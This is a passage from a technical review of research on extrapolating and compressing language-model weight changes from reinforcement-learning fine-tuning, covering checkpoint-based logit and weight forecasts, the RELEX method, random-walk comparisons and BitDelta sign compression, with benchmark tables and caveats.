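They also prove that, while the model stays close to its starting weights, the average update points in roughly one fixed direction. The update's strength is proportional to √(p/(1 − p)), where p is the success rate, so it quadruples as p rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The proof therefore gives weaker support for the weights moving at a constant rate than for their moving in a constant direction.

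For the forecasts, they used checkpoints from the training of DeepScaleR, the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. To predict the logits at a later step t, they scaled the logit difference between steps t₀ and t₁ by a factor α, as decoding-time realignment does, and set α = (t − t₀)/(t₁ − t₀).

The table compares the predicted logits with actual training:

| Test | Actual training | Predicted logits |
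|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 41.9 | 44.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 31.4 | 33.3 |
| MATH500 | 88.0 | 89.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 17.9 | 19.8 |

The average rose 4.2%, from 44.8 to 46.7. An accurate forecast would have matched the real checkpoint, so beating it is evidence that the forecast's direction is useful, not that the forecast is accurate. Wang and colleagues think the forecast avoids damage from late training. The coding scores fit this explanation, since ordinary training scored 28.6 on coding after 1,200 steps in another of their comparisons, well above both coding scores here.

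The same scaling works for weights. With weights predicted from the checkpoints at steps 0 and 300, accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked at a predicted step of about 900 and then declined. To limit the errors, the researchers alternated real training with predicted steps. With 20 real steps for every 100 predicted ones, the model passed 38% on AIME 2024 after 180 real steps, while ordinary training took 1,100, or 6.1 times as many. But reaching 40% took 900 real steps with the best schedule reported, a speedup of only 1.6 times.

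### RELEX

In May 2026, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, introduced RELEX, which uses every early checkpoint instead of two:

1. Run the first 75 or 100 steps of reinforcement learning and save the model after each one.
2. For each weight tensor (usually a matrix), subtract the starting weights from every checkpoint and write each result as one long row of numbers.
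3. Use singular value decomposition to find the single direction v that best fits all the rows.
4. Measure how far each checkpoint has moved along v, and fit a line, at + b, to these distances.
5. Predict the weights at a later step T as W₀ + (aT + b)v, where W₀ is the starting tensor.

Wei and colleagues call RELEX a "rank-1" method, but they use the term differently from Cai and colleagues. If three checkpoints had moved from the starting weights by B, 2B and 3B, where B is a full-rank matrix, RELEX would still find a single direction. RELEX therefore tests whether the weights move in a straight line during training, not whether the change to each matrix is low-rank.

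The table compares RELEX with the full 500 steps of training and with the two-checkpoint weight forecast:

| Model | Steps used | MATH: before | MATH: two checkpoints | MATH: RELEX | MATH: full training | Six-test average: RELEX | Six-test average: full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 75 | 48.2 | 70.4 | 71.6 | 71.5 | 30.0 | 28.4 |
| Qwen3 4B base | 75 | 64.0 | 82.8 | 85.6 | 85.5 | 43.0 | 42.3 |
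| Qwen3 8B base | 100 | 73.9 | 87.2 | 87.4 | 88.5 | 46.2 | 47.1 |

RELEX roughly matched full training with 15% to 20% of the steps, but most of the improvement came early. For the smallest model, the prediction for step 100 reached 84% of the full gain, scoring 67.8. Predicting 400 steps further added only 3.8 points. Amplifying the early change, as ExPO does, gave 67.7.

Adding more directions didn't help. With five directions per tensor instead of one, the smallest model scored 70.6. Replacing the line with a cubic curve cut its score to 0.1.

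Longer forecasts were unreliable. When RELEX used 125 real steps to predict step 1,000, the smallest model still scored 71.6, but the 4-billion-parameter model fell to 50.9, below its score before training. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 85.6 with 125 real steps but only 22.7 with 50. No single number of real steps worked best for every model, so anyone using RELEX would have to test its predictions.

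### Similar scores from different weights

Wei and colleagues also compared the weights that RELEX predicted for the smallest model, using 75 real steps, with those that training actually produced. The table adds what RELEX would give for a random walk, in which every step goes in a new random direction:

| Predicted change compared with the true one | Step 100 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity, RELEX | 0.72 | 0.35 |
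| Cosine similarity, random walk | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Relative length, RELEX | 1.26 | 2.70 |
| Relative length, random walk | 1.17 | 2.47 |

By step 500, the predicted change was 2.70 times as long as the true one and pointed in a very different direction. The predicted weights were therefore about 2.5 times as far from the true weights as the starting weights were, so predicting no change would have been more accurate. Yet the model with the predicted weights scored 71.6 on MATH, compared with 71.5 for the model with the true weights.

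The part of the predicted change that lies along the true change is about 95% of the true change's length (2.70 × 0.35). The rest is a much larger movement at right angles to the true change. The score can still hold if most of this sideways movement has little effect on the model's math ability. The sideways movement grows with the length of the forecast, which may be why long forecasts eventually failed. This calculation is rough because the reported figures are averages over many tensors.

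The true path probably contains a lot of irrelevant movement too. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) proved that even a random walk looks low-dimensional, with about 60% of its variance around the path's average lying along one direction. RELEX measures variation from the starting point instead. Measured that way, a random walk's main direction holds 81% of all the variation and 84% of the variation in the top five directions. For one typical tensor in RELEX, the main direction held 81.4% of the variation in the top five. A random walk's movement along its main direction also fits a straight line with an R² of 0.96, not far below the 0.98 that RELEX exceeded for most tensors. Neither RELEX result is therefore strong evidence of a simple path.

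Training is not just a random walk, since it improves the model, but a small consistent push could be hidden in the noise. Wang and colleagues found that individual gradients had a correlation below 0.03 with the main direction of training. A consistent push grows in proportion to the number of steps, while random movement grows only with the square root, so even a weak push eventually exceeds the random movement. Regressing a random walk on time gives an average R² of about 0.44, and the individual weights in their runs followed straight lines more closely than that, though Wang and colleagues left out weights that never changed.

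Other work also gives reasons to doubt that weights move along a single straight path during training. In *PRISM* (2026), reinforcement learning ran for up to 960 steps, and the weights moved most of their total distance in the first 200 to 400. *Recoverable but Not Stationary* (2026) concludes that linear structure in trained networks is real but local, and shifts as training continues. For models with billions of parameters, its evidence of low rank was distinguishable from noise in only some settings.

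RELEX therefore supports only the claim that early checkpoints contain a direction along which math scores keep improving for a while. It doesn't show the stronger claim that early training determines the later weights. The predicted and real models could still differ in behavior that the math tests don't measure, such as refusals.

### Compressing the difference

Compression tests how much detail in a weight difference matters. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *BitDelta*, kept only the sign of each weight's change and one shared size for each matrix. They set the size to the average absolute change, then adjusted it so that the compressed model's logits matched the original's on 800 short texts. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, alongside low-rank versions of the same difference:

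| Version | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0 | 13.6 | – |
| Chat model | 45.3 | 22.7 | 6.56 |
| Signs only | 45.0 | 20.2 | 6.47 |
| Rank 16 | 42.4 | 5.1 | 4.99 |
| Rank 128 | 43.3 | 11.8 | 5.85 |

Keeping only the signs preserved most of the chat model's behavior, while the low-rank versions lost much of it. Storage size doesn't explain the difference, because for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-128 version at 16 bits per number takes as much space as one sign per weight. The adjustment step lowered the rank-128 version's GSM8K score, but even without that step it scored 17.8, below the signs-only version.

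A difference can therefore be easy to compress without being low-rank. The exact size of each weight's change seems to matter little, but the method still stores a separate sign for each of several billion weights. Here, too, different weights produce similar behavior. If the changes follow a normal distribution, the signs-only difference has a cosine similarity of only about 0.80 with the original difference.

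The weight changes in newer models may be harder to compress. In *D-QRELO*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning on more data makes these changes larger and more complex, and that earlier compression methods fail on models trained with large datasets. Their method stores the signs of the weight changes and adds a low-rank correction for the remaining error.

### Preference training and checkable answers

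The evidence for low rank and straight paths comes almost entirely from reinforcement learning on checkable answers. This includes the single components, the 13 trained numbers, the linear forecasts and RELEX. Most of these tests used math problems and Qwen models, though Wang and colleagues trained a model to follow checkable instructions in one of their 12 runs. These tests don't show whether training with a learned reward model, as in RLHF, follows similarly straight paths.

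For preference training, ExPO supports the first sense, a useful line through the weights. The evidence on rank is less favorable. Mukherjee and colleagues found nearly full-rank changes after both DPO and KTO, another preference-training method, although they didn't test whether a few components of those changes would have been enough. Compressing weight differences to signs only worked for Llama 2 chat and for Zephyr, whose MT-Bench score fell only from 7.18 to 7.00. But those differences were measured from the base model, so they include supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training.

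Most of these studies also put the simplified change back into the model it came from. LSSF comes closest to testing transfer, since it restored refusals in fine-tuned models with a low-rank part of a safety vector. A more direct test would simplify the update from one release of a model, add it to the next release, and compare the result with that of transferring the full update.
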